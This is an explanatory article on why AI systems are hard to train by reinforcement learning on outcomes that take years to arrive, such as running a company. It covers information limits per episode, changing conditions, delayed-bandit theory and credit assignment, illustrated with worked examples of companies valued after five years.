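# Why AI systems cannot easily be trained on outcomes that take years to arrive

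## What is outcome-based training, and which outcomes take years?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The method produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. Since 2024, AI companies have also used it heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to teach them to write software, solve math problems and operate other programs.

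In these cases the score arrives soon after the work ends, but the results of much other work take years to arrive. A pharmaceutical company learns whether a compound makes a good medicine about a decade after choosing it, and a government that reorganises its schools has to wait until the children have grown up to see the results. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can be used to train AI systems on such tasks, and about whether it would be good or bad for safety if it could not.

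### The training loop

Suppose a language model is being trained to fix a bug in a computer program. It reads the code, runs some commands, edits a few files and stops. A grader, in this case a set of automated tests, runs the edited program and returns 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Training software then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers inside its neural network, so that the actions that worked become more likely next time. Barber and Denain describe current practice similarly. For the research institute Epoch AI, they interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the firms that supply them.

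An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final score, which is called the reward. The policy, stored in the model's weights, is the rule the model uses to choose its actions.

The model attempts each task many times from the same starting point. *ROSE* (2026) describes the sequence in one such training system. At each turn, the model observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state. When the attempt ends, a separate program scores it with a single number. The system then updates the model's weights and uses the new weights for the next round of attempts.

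The training loop depends on comparing many finished attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests, so the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average, and each failing one scores 0.25 below it. The update makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. (Some versions also divide the differences by the spread of the scores.) If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts.

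### Delay and horizon

A reward can be far away because of a long delay, which is the calendar time between an action and its reward, or a long horizon, which is the number of decisions in an episode.

Suppose an AI system designs a bridge, a contractor builds it, and the city finds out over the following decades whether it lasts. The horizon is a single decision, and the delay is perhaps fifty years. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that engineers don't wait that long to judge a design, because they can test its stability before anyone builds it. Running a company has both a long horizon and a long delay, because it involves thousands of decisions about prices, staff and products, and it takes years before anybody can say how they turned out.

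Current AI training often combines a long horizon with a short delay. A model that writes a whole software package makes hundreds of decisions, and tests score the result the same afternoon. Engineers call such tasks "long-horizon" because of the number of decisions, regardless of how soon the result arrives. That number depends on whether a researcher counts each word, each line of reasoning or each command as one decision.

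Long horizons and long delays cause different problems. With a long horizon, it is hard to tell which of many decisions led to the reward. With a long delay, few rewards arrive, and those that do reflect the world as it was some years ago. Faster computers can shorten the delay for a software task, where much of the wait is for computation, but not for a test of how concrete ages.

### Judging the result or judging the plan

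The loop described above is outcome-based training, which changes a system according to the measured result of its actions in the world. The alternative, process-based feedback, changes a system according to a judgement of its reasoning or plan, before anyone knows the result.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school arithmetic. One model learned only from whether its final number was right, and another learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time respectively. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers contained at least one wrong step, against 11.4% for the model that imitated solutions. These are old models, and the estimates of wrong steps are noisy. Arithmetic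 is also a mild case, because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues expected the two methods to differ more in other fields. As a rule of thumb, they suggested using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process-based feedback elsewhere.

Process-based feedback requires someone who understands the task. For example, developers can train a chip-layout system on outcomes by measuring the finished chip's area and how much power it draws, but to train it on process they need a person who can tell a good layout decision from a bad one.

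In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought argues for process-based systems and compares them with outcome-based ones, using business advice as an example. An outcome-based adviser would learn about trades, product launches and hiring from the returns that followed. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a human supervisor who had examined them with AI tools. Ought also describes a mixture, in which the adviser proposes several decisions that look equally sensible and a separate predictor of long-term results chooses among them.

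Process-based feedback removes the wait on slow tasks, because a supervisor can judge a business plan as soon as it is written. But this judgment doesn't establish whether the plan would work. If the supervisor has mistaken ideas about what makes companies succeed, the AI adviser will learn them too, and no result will arrive during training to correct either of them.

### What language models train on now

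*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of reward in current use. The first is human feedback, where people's judgements of the model's answers determine the score. The second is verifiable answers, which a program can check against a known solution or a set of tests. The third and newest is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A second language model checks the answer against each criterion and combines the results into a single number. The last two sources need only a computer, so the score can come soon after the answer.

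*What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, observed that rewards mostly came from one interaction at a time, such as a coding task, a mathematical answer or a search for information. It described tasks whose feedback takes hours or days as an open problem and was somewhat pessimistic about them.

Engineers have since trained models on tasks that take hours. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trains models to build entire software packages from a written description. Attempts by the smaller of its two models lasted 1.93 hours on average. With the larger model, 61% of the tasks had at least one attempt that ran for four hours or more, and the model's score on a public test still rose from 52.5% to 58.5% after 48 updates, which took about 75 hours. A separate evaluator model scored the code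 with independently written tests. It could also score unfinished attempts, because a partly built software package can still be run and inspected.

Each update of the smaller model used 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 512 attempts. The first twelve updates therefore used 6,144 attempts and took about sixteen hours. Run one after another, at the average length, the same attempts would have taken more than a year. Wang and colleagues could finish sooner because they ran hundreds of attempts at once on identical copies of the same starting files.

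Users can supply the reward as well. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its programming model. Cursor releases a version, observes how programmers respond to its edits during real work, turns the responses into rewards and can release an improved version about five hours later. Most interactions are short, so the response usually arrives within an hour of the edit. Cursor reports that its earlier model, which suggests code as the programmer types, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. In the company's own comparison between versions of the newer model, the gains were modest. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues expect user responses to become rarer as the model takes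 on longer jobs, but also more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

All of these rewards measure something that can be observed quickly. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines four of them (tests, rubrics, user feedback and an evaluator model that inspects the finished code) and treats each as a stand-in for what the user wanted. A program may pass its tests today but prove impossible to maintain three years later, and all four rewards are assigned too early to reflect that.

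### Results that take years, or never come

The table lists four tasks whose outcomes take a long time to arrive. The delays are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the stages of each task, and individual cases vary widely.

| Task | The result that matters | Rough delay | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a drug | Patients live longer or better | Ten years or more | Laboratory work, several rounds of human trials and a regulator's review follow one another |
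| Building a company | Lasting profit, or a sale | Five to ten years | Products, customers and staff accumulate slowly |
| Reforming schools | What pupils know and earn as adults | Thirteen to twenty-five years | A child who starts at five leaves at eighteen and then has to find work |
| Building infrastructure | Decades of safe and useful service | Twenty to a hundred years | Construction takes years, and wear shows only with use |

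Ought gives a similar list, including decades-long forecasts, government policy and institutional planning, and describes gathering outcome data for such tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

Training on an outcome is sometimes impossible. When a drug company drops one compound in favour of another, nobody ever learns what the dropped one would have done. Other outcomes occur but cannot be measured. Uesato and colleagues, for example, ask how one would establish that an AI system had changed its users' preferences. Events can also prevent an outcome from occurring. If a competitor buys a firm in its third year, the firm will never have a five-year value as an independent business.

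A training system has to treat a missing result differently from a bad one. Wang and colleagues leave an attempt out of training if its evaluation never yields a valid score, because recording it as a failure would teach the model something false. This rule is harmless for software, at least when the evaluator fails at random, but it would do harm in training on company outcomes. It would leave out firms that competitors buy early, which are probably not a random selection and will include some of the best.

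### A company with a five-year reward

In a typical example, an AI system runs a small company. It sets prices, hires people, chooses suppliers and decides what to sell. After five years, somebody estimates what the company is worth, and that amount is the reward.

The episode lasts five years. If the system makes ten significant decisions on each of 250 working days a year, the horizon is 12,500 decisions. The delay before the reward ranges from five years for a price set in the first week to a few days for a decision to hire a manager in the last week, although most of that manager's work will happen after the valuation and affect the reward only as far as the valuer foresees it. The reward is also harder to establish than whether a test was passed, because shares in a small company seldom trade and its value is whatever a buyer offers or an appraiser estimates.

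Five years is about 23,000 times as long as the average attempt in Alibaba's training of its smaller model. Cost differs too. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing for all the training on one task, and running even a very small company for five years would cost more than that.

### The argument and its two readings

The case against training on such a reward has three premises.

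1. Few episodes finish. A system that must see the result of one attempt before it improves the next gets two rounds in a decade, and every attempt uses up a real company.
2. The world drifts. Customers, competitors and technology change during the five years, so the reward shows which actions used to lead to good results.
3. Nobody can assign the credit. A single number arrives for 12,500 decisions, along with the effects of luck and of everything other people did. Credit assignment is already a growing difficulty, Cursor reports, in programming attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words).

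Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay gives one version of the argument that delay rules out outcome-based training for work whose results take years.

One reading of "rules out" is that such training is impossible, which is hard to defend. An investor with enough money could found 512 companies tomorrow, matching the number of attempts behind one of Alibaba's updates, put a copy of the same model in charge of each, wait five years and update the model once on the results. The training signal might be weak and out of date. The premises give reasons to expect little from this update, but they don't show that it would be worthless.

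The other, more interesting reading is that slow outcomes cannot be the main source of a system's skill. On this reading, a five-year result could still correct a system that had learned its skill in another way. AI systems could even become excellent at running companies if they learned from old business records, early measurements, simulated markets or the example of human managers. Barak and Edelman accept that somebody may build a system that plans over years.

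The two readings also differ in what evidence would refute them. One clear case of a system that improved by learning from results that arrived years after its decisions would refute the claim of impossibility. That case would not refute the weaker claim, and neither would an AI system that ran a company brilliantly for five years, unless the system had learned to do so mostly from results that took years to arrive.

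## How much can be learned before the world changes?

The argument's first two premises are that few episodes finish and that the world changes while they run. How much this hinders training depends partly on how much a system can learn from each result, which has an upper limit when the reward is simple.

### What one result can teach

Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one answer was already nearly certain, hearing that answer provides much less than a bit.

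The philosopher Toby Ord applied this measure to AI training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. A typical model chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens, so it can learn at most about 16 bits from each one, the amount of information needed to identify it. But the preceding words usually make the next one fairly easy to guess, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pre-training. As a rough check, he divides the amount of information GPT-4's weights can hold by the number of tokens it trained on, and again gets about 3 bits per token.

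A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is, and a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its reward therefore learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote about a million tokens per attempt. At that length, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a model has to write its attempts one token at a time, which takes much more computing than reading existing text.

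Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may fall short of them in either kind of training. A graded score can provide more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He adds that bits differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, but knowing the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment is of very little use.

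Reinforcement learning has also worked much better than a ratio of a million to one would suggest. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in great depth but does little for other skills. DeepMind's board-game program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child, and training a DeepMind agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. If Ord is right, reinforcement learning is a poor way to train an AI to run a company, because that takes many skills at once.

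Another possible explanation is that pre-training has already given the model most of the skills it needs, and the reward only has to select among them. Selection takes little information, since ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 options.

### The results of a thousand companies

Suppose an investor puts copies of one model in charge of 1,000 companies, and after five years 10% of them have succeeded. Success is the rarer result, so it is more informative. Each success provides log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, and each failure log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.152 bits. The average company therefore provides

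0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.469 bits,

and all 1,000 together provide at most 469 bits. At 3 bits per token, a model gets as much from 156 tokens of text, or a paragraph of about 120 words. It would take about 640,000 companies to match a book of 100,000 tokens.

The limit is higher if the reward is the company's value rather than a pass or fail. Suppose the values range from $100,000 to $100 million, and an appraiser can only get within a factor of two of the right figure. The appraiser can then tell apart about ten levels, so each company provides at most 3.3 bits. The real figure would be lower, because most small companies would fall into the bottom few levels. Even at 3.3 bits each, the 1,000 companies would provide only as much information as 1,100 tokens of text.

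A few hundred bits can still be valuable if they answer the right question. Suppose 500 of the companies sell subscriptions and 500 charge customers once, and that 65 of the first group succeed but only 35 of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 400 such experiments. The investor would have a fairly reliable answer to one big question about strategy. But a manager also needs thousands of smaller skills, and the same results would contain very little information about each.

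The 469 bits include only the final scores. Each company also leaves five years of emails, accounts and customer complaints, which contain far more information. A founder whose company fails learns from these as well as from the failure. A model could do the same if somebody could work out which recorded events led to the failure.

### Four rounds in twenty years

Ord quotes Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman observes that current training methods produce roughly one bit of learning per attempted task. This is workable for tasks that take seconds or minutes, but for projects that take a month, he writes, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." He suspects that long tasks will require systems that learn more from each example, as people do. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while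 Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours when Newman wrote in 2025 and were still working up to motorways and snow.

If each attempt yields one bit, a five-year company would provide information sixty times more slowly than a month-long project. Running many attempts at once raises the rate. The investor with 1,000 companies gets up to 469 bits every five years, or almost eight a month, and would get ten times as many with 10,000 companies.

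Investing in more companies doesn't allow more updates, though. The investor still has to wait five years for each update, so twenty years allow four. At that pace, the 48 updates that Alibaba's larger model went through in about 75 hours would take 240 years.

The number of rounds matters because a system can learn some lessons only after it has learned others. Suppose that most companies in the first round run out of cash in their second year. Few will ever employ a hundred people, so the results will contain almost nothing about how to manage that many. After the first update, more companies survive, grow and make new mistakes, which the next update can correct. A larger first round helps somewhat, because a few more companies survive by luck. And if the investor can list all the promising strategies in advance, one very large round may be enough to compare them. But that round can't test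 a strategy that nobody would think of before seeing its results.

The investor could also stagger the starts, founding 200 companies every year instead of 1,000 every five years. The first results would arrive in year five and new ones every year after that, so the model could be updated sixteen times in twenty years. But each result would still come from a policy that was five years old. The companies that finish in year ten would have started in year five, and the model would have been updated four more times since. Interconnects describes a similar problem for tasks that take hours or days. The usual training methods are designed for attempts from the current version of the model or the one just before it, and developers would have to adapt these methods to learn reliably from older attempts.

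Staggering the start dates doesn't increase the number of generations that can learn from earlier ones either. A company can benefit only from the results of companies that started at least five years before it, so twenty years allows at most four generations. The investor could install each new version of the model in companies that are already running, as a real firm probably would, but each final valuation would then reflect the work of up to five versions.

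Companies that run at the same time also go through the same economic conditions. If a recession starts in 2029, it hits all 1,000 companies founded in 2026. The investor can still compare subscriptions with one-off charges, because both groups went through the same recession, but the results won't show which is better in a boom. The investor gets a thousand results, all from the same five years. The companies may also compete with each other for customers, which never happens to copies of a software task. Interconnects argues more generally that developers can rely less on parallel or repeated attempts as problems get harder.

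If each company needs $1 million, a round costs $1 billion, or about $2 million per bit, and four rounds cost $4 billion. Selling the successful companies would recover some of this. If all 100 in a round sold for $10 million each, the round would pay for itself. So money may not be the main obstacle. An investor with more money could fund more companies in each round, but could still fit only four rounds into the twenty years.

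The best-known successes of reinforcement learning avoided this limit because computers can play games much faster than people do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained on about 45,000 years of play in ten months. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, so it finished roughly 500 million games. Four rounds of 1,000 companies would give the investor 20,000 years of experience, a little under half as much as OpenAI Five had, but only 4,000 finished companies to learn from.

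A language model would need fewer attempts than this comparison suggests, because AlphaZero and OpenAI Five started with no skill. Alibaba's smaller model, which could already program, used only 6,144 attempts for its first twelve updates. Four thousand companies might therefore be a reasonable number of attempts for a capable model, but the limit of four rounds is harder to overcome.

### When the world changes during the wait

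So far, the results have been few but accurate. If the world changes before they arrive, they may also be wrong.

*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) studies learners that face both delayed rewards and changing conditions. One of its examples is a website that recommends books and only later receives data on whether people read them. At each of T steps, the learner chooses one of K actions, such as recommending a particular book, and the reward arrives D steps later. The actions' chances of success change abruptly at certain times, and the learner is not told in advance when.

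Vernade and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best action:

R(T) = Σ [ρ*(t) − ρ(t, A(t))], summed over the steps t = 1 to T.

Here ρ(t, A(t)) is the expected reward of the action the learner chose at step t, and ρ*(t) is the expected reward of the best action at that step. The learner is getting better if regret grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero, but not if regret grows in proportion to T.

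In a world that never changes, a long delay does limited damage. If each result takes D steps to arrive, the learner has none for the first D steps and then receives them at a steady rate. The delay adds a one-time amount to the regret, proportional to D.

After every abrupt change, the learner again has to wait for useful results. If results take D steps to arrive, those that arrive in the first D steps after a change all come from actions taken before it, so the learner has no information about how things work now. If the world changes every D steps, there are T/D changes in T steps, and the learner loses about D steps to each, or about T in total. Every result is then obsolete when it arrives, so the learner never finds out how things currently work.

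The table applies this to results that take five years, assuming that the investor starts new companies all the time.

| The world changes every | Years with only outdated results | Years with some current results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 10 years | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 years | 5 of 5 | None |

When changes come every ten years, the system has current information only half the time. Half of its results are also wasted, because companies that start in the second half of each decade finish after the next change.

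Most real changes affect only some of what a manager needs to know, so the table is too pessimistic in counting all earlier results as worthless after each change. A new kind of advertising, for example, doesn't change how to read a balance sheet. The table is also too optimistic, because in the model a change after an action doesn't affect the reward for that action, whereas a company's valuation depends on what happens in the years before it. If conditions change two years after a company's founding and it is valued three years later, its value reflects both periods and doesn't clearly show what works in either.

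A cleverer algorithm can't remove the repeated cost. Vernade and colleagues show that for any method that uses only the final rewards, there is some problem on which its regret is at least of the order of

min{T, √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D},

where Γ is the number of changes. The square root is the ordinary cost of finding the best of K actions again in each stable period. The last term, (Γ + 1)D, adds one full delay for every such period. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every slow task in a changing world is this hard.

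### How early signals can rescue learning

The situation improves if something informative happens soon after the action. The website sees immediately whether a user downloads a book, even if it takes weeks to find out whether the user reads it. Tastes change, so the chance that a recommendation leads to a download changes too. But Vernade and colleagues assume that once someone has downloaded a book, the chance that they will read it stays the same. The expected reward of an action a at step t is then

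ρ(t, a) = Σ p(t, s | a) × θ(s), summed over the possible signals s.

Here p(t, s | a) is the chance at time t that action a leads to signal s. This chance can change at any time, but θ(s), the average final reward after signal s, is fixed.

Their algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, estimates the two parts separately. It estimates p from only the most recent W steps, because older data may come from before a change. These data are available without delay. It estimates θ from every final reward that has arrived, however old, because θ is constant. It then takes the most favourable values that are plausible given the data and chooses the action that looks best under them. This makes it try actions it has little data about.

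With high probability, the regret of this algorithm is at most of the order of

Γ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + D,

leaving out logarithms and treating the numbers of actions and signals as constants. The delay D now appears only once, regardless of how often the world changes. The first term is the cost of relearning which actions lead to which signals. It grows more slowly than T as long as changes are rare compared with the number of steps. To get this guarantee, somebody has to choose W using a rough idea of how often changes occur.

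In the company example, the early signal might be whether customers renew after three months. The system would have to wait five years only once, to learn how much a renewing customer adds to the company's value. After that, when tastes changed, it could find out within months which products now led to renewals.

Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of 8,000 steps, with changes at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 and delays of 100, 500 or 1,000 steps. It did better than standard methods that ignored the early signals. The regret of those methods kept growing in proportion to time. With long delays, so did the regret of a method that was told exactly when each change occurred, apparently because it still had to wait for results.

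The guarantee depends on the surrogacy condition, which is that actions affect the final reward only through the early signal and that the link between the two never changes. Vernade and colleagues tested violations of this condition by making the reward depend directly on the action in a fraction of the steps. In a simple test without delays or changes, the algorithm still did well when that fraction was 10%. At 30%, it failed if the direct effect was strong enough to change which action was best. A manager could create this kind of problem by offering discounts that raise renewals but lose the company money.

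### The model also goes out of date

The system being trained is part of the world that changes. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes mean little, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. But the longest lead after GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only 98 days.

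A five-year trial that began with GPT-4 on its release day would end in March 2028. By June 2026, with more than a third of the trial left, seventeen newer models had led the index. If each model led for seven weeks, about 37 would lead during a five-year episode.

Nobody would want to update GPT-4's weights in 2028, but developers could still use the companies' records to train whatever model they had by then. How much this would help depends on what the records contain. If customers left whenever prices rose by more than a tenth, a newer model could use that fact about customers. If companies failed because GPT-4 lost track of its commitments to suppliers, the newer model might not have that weakness. It would also have weaknesses of its own, and the records would contain no evidence about those.

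Developers could avoid this by keeping the same model for twenty years and updating it after every round. But the model would fall further and further behind its competitors, and at the recent pace of improvement, four updates seem unlikely to make up for that.

### What stays the same for decades

Some of what a system could learn from slow results doesn't change much even in fifty years. Steel rusts and concrete cracks the same way they did in 1980. Whether a compound damages the liver depends on human biology, which changes little during a ten-year drug programme. People tend to buy less of something when its price goes up, and companies that can't pay their bills tend to close.

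Drift is therefore a much stronger objection for some tasks than for others. It is weakest for infrastructure and fairly weak for drugs, although the treatments a new drug has to beat may improve during its trials. Schools are a mixed case, because the way children learn to read probably changes little in twenty years, but the jobs that pay well when they grow up may change a lot. Drift is probably most serious for companies, whose success depends on competitors, fashions and technology.

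A stable world doesn't make results arrive any faster, however. If it takes fifty years to find out whether a bridge design is sound, engineers can complete only two rounds of building and observing in a century, even if concrete never changes.

When the world changes slowly, there is also less reason to wait for new results. If a result from five years ago is still a good guide, results from twenty years ago may be too, and people have already written many of those down. Some of them will be in a language model's pre-training data. New trials would add the most where no such records exist, for example with a new building material or a company organised in a way that only AI systems could manage. In those cases developers would have to wait for the results, and they couldn't know in advance how long the results would remain a good guide.

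## Can a result be traced to the decisions behind it?

Suppose one of the investor's companies is worth $20 million after five years. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of the AI system's 12,500 decisions contributed to that value. This problem would be hard even if the world never changed.

### Rewarding every decision alike

A training loop that only compares each attempt with the average doesn't try to separate good decisions from bad ones. It is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the weights after each episode in the direction

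Σ (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s), summed over every decision in the episode.

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. R is the episode's reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. R − b is the same for every decision in the episode, so if a company did better than average, the update makes all 12,500 of its decisions more likely, including the decision to sign an overpriced lease in its second year.

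The method works because these errors cancel out over many episodes. Some successful companies sign overpriced leases, but unsuccessful ones do so slightly more often. With enough companies, the updates that discourage such leases outweigh the ones that encourage them.

The training signal for each decision gets noisier as the number of decisions grows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. In one programming set-up it covers, an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the model runs one wrong command on the third turn and fails, the update discourages dozens of correct actions as strongly as the wrong one. As a rule of thumb, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task with a pass-or-fail reward than in a single-turn task. Developers can compensate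 by running more attempts, as long as each one takes little time and computing power.

### Forty thousand companies for one decision

By a standard statistical estimate, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups of attempts takes about 16/d² attempts in each group. That many attempts gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

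Suppose that company values have a standard deviation of $5 million, and that one decision, such as offering a longer guarantee, raises the average value by $100,000. The effect is 0.02 standard deviations, so the investor needs

16 / 0.02² = 40,000 companies

with the longer guarantee and another 40,000 without it. At $1 million each, they would cost $80 billion.

An effect ten times as large needs only a hundredth as many companies, or 400 in each group. The gap between subscriptions and one-off charges in the earlier example was about this large, so 1,000 companies were enough to detect it. Early measurements often show larger effects than final ones, because fewer other events have had time to interfere. If the longer guarantee raises renewals after three months by 0.2 standard deviations, the investor can detect this with 400 companies in each group, although renewals may be a poor proxy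 for final value.

An effect of 0.02 is plausible for one decision among thousands. Suppose that decisions explain half of the variation in company values and luck explains the rest. If all 12,500 decisions were independent choices between two options and mattered equally, each would shift the final value by only about 0.013 standard deviations, and detecting that shift would take 100,000 companies in each group. Real decisions matter unequally. The choice of product, for example, might shift the value by half a standard deviation, which 64 companies in each group would be enough to detect.

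The investor can use the same set of companies to measure the effect of each decision. Suppose every company makes every decision by flipping a coin. To measure the effect of the guarantee, the investor compares the 40,000 companies that offered it with the 40,000 that didn't. To measure the effect of a hiring rule, the investor divides the same 80,000 companies by whether they adopted the rule. The other decisions roughly balance out in each comparison because the companies made them at random. Training works similarly when a model chooses its actions partly at random.

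This design measures the average effect of each decision, but it is much worse at showing how decisions interact. For example, a longer guarantee might pay off only if the product rarely breaks. The investor needs four times as many companies to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size, and 12,500 decisions form about 78 million pairs that could interact. Many decisions also come up in only some companies, since a firm that never opens a second shop never has to choose a manager for it.

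A system can improve without being sure about any single decision. In a comparison across 1,000 companies, the better of two options that differ by 0.02 standard deviations comes out ahead about 62% of the time. If a system made thousands of small adjustments on evidence this weak, more of them would help than harm. The final results are therefore useful even for small decisions, but a system that depended on them would improve very slowly.

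### Dead ends and resets

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman are more pessimistic, arguing in Claim 4 that the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. If a system receives a reward only after H steps, and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of getting a meaningful signal falls exponentially with H.

If each step carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of completing H steps is 0.99^H. That is about 37% for 100 steps but only 0.004% for 1,000, so a system would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to complete the longer task once. It would learn nothing from a round in which every attempt failed.

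Barak and Edelman use this to explain why AlphaZero's success at chess may not carry over to the real world. Chess allows few legal moves in each position, and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. A system that could recognise each dead end immediately and go back one step would need about 1,010 actions to get through the 1,000 steps, compared with about 2.3 million if it had to start again from the beginning each time.

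Researchers can often use resets with language models too. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, goes back to a point partway through a mathematical solution and has the model finish it several times. The share of correct endings estimates how promising the partial solution was. But a company cannot go back to March 2027 and try a different price.

Without resets, records can be misleading. Suppose that managers raise prices when customers seem eager and cut them when customers seem reluctant, but nobody records how eager the customers were. If all the companies do equally well, nobody could tell from their records whether a price rise helps or hurts the average company. Zhang proves that when records leave out something that influenced both the decision and the result, it may be impossible to tell even whether the decision helped or harmed. Choosing prices at random would solve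 this, but it would mean deliberately charging some customers the wrong price.

The exponential decline in Claim 4 depends heavily on the risk per step. If half of all companies survive five years and 12,500 decisions, the average risk of failure per decision is only about 1 in 18,000. If a system starts out as competent as an ordinary manager, many of its companies would therefore survive. When some companies survive, the failures are also informative, and their results arrive as soon as the company goes bankrupt, which could be in its fourth month. Claim 4 is a strong objection to training a system from scratch on long tasks, but a much weaker one to improving a system that is already fairly good at them.

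### What the theory of long horizons shows

Dead ends are one reason to expect exponential difficulty. Another is that, as *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon. Twenty choices between two options allow about a million sequences.

But a learner doesn't always have to try them all. Wang, Du and colleagues proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) that in some problems the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Two other researchers had conjectured in 2018 that the number must grow at least in proportion to the horizon.

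The proof has four main assumptions. The number of possible situations and actions is limited. The same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each result, whether it comes early or late in the episode. The learner sees a reward after every step. The rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 over an episode, so longer episodes don't allow a larger total reward.

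Under these assumptions, a long episode is partly an advantage, because it contains more observations. The learner records what happened each time it took a given action in a given situation. It can then combine these observations to simulate strategies it has never tried. Once it knows that an action leads to a dead end in a certain situation, it can also avoid taking that action there in every later episode.

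The method of Wang, Du and colleagues takes an impractical amount of computing. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient one under the same assumptions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs at most

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. Any method needs about SA/ε² episodes even for problems with a single step, so the long horizon adds little when ε is small.

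With 10 situations, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 episodes. But a company described by only twenty yes-or-no facts can be in about a million situations, and with ten actions the formula gives about 100 trillion episodes. The formula also assumes that the rules stay fixed, but markets change during a company's five years. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the rules can differ at every step, regret unavoidably grows by a factor of √H, or about 112 for 12,500 decisions.

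### When only the final result is visible

These theorems also assume that the learner sees how much each step earned. A company whose only reward is its final valuation doesn't provide that information. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive one number at the end of each episode. Its algorithm looks for a hidden reward for each step such that the rewards add up to the totals it has observed. It also estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, and tries the most promising strategy that fits the evidence.

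The algorithm needs at most about C × H³/ε² episodes, again leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. C is the coverability, which is low if one fixed sample of situations and actions can represent whatever any policy would encounter. The result allows a huge number of possible situations, but it assumes that the total is a sum of contributions from each step. It also assumes that the developer has chosen a family of functions that contains the true rewards and the true value of each situation. The family must still contain the answer whenever the algorithm calculates a situation's value from the values of the situations that follow it.

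In this setting, a learner that sees only the total reward needs roughly H times as many episodes as one that sees the reward for each step. But Chen and colleagues also constructed a problem with only two steps where the gap is much larger. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the learner sees only the total, compared with quadratically if it sees each step's reward. So a short horizon doesn't guarantee that a learner can assign credit.

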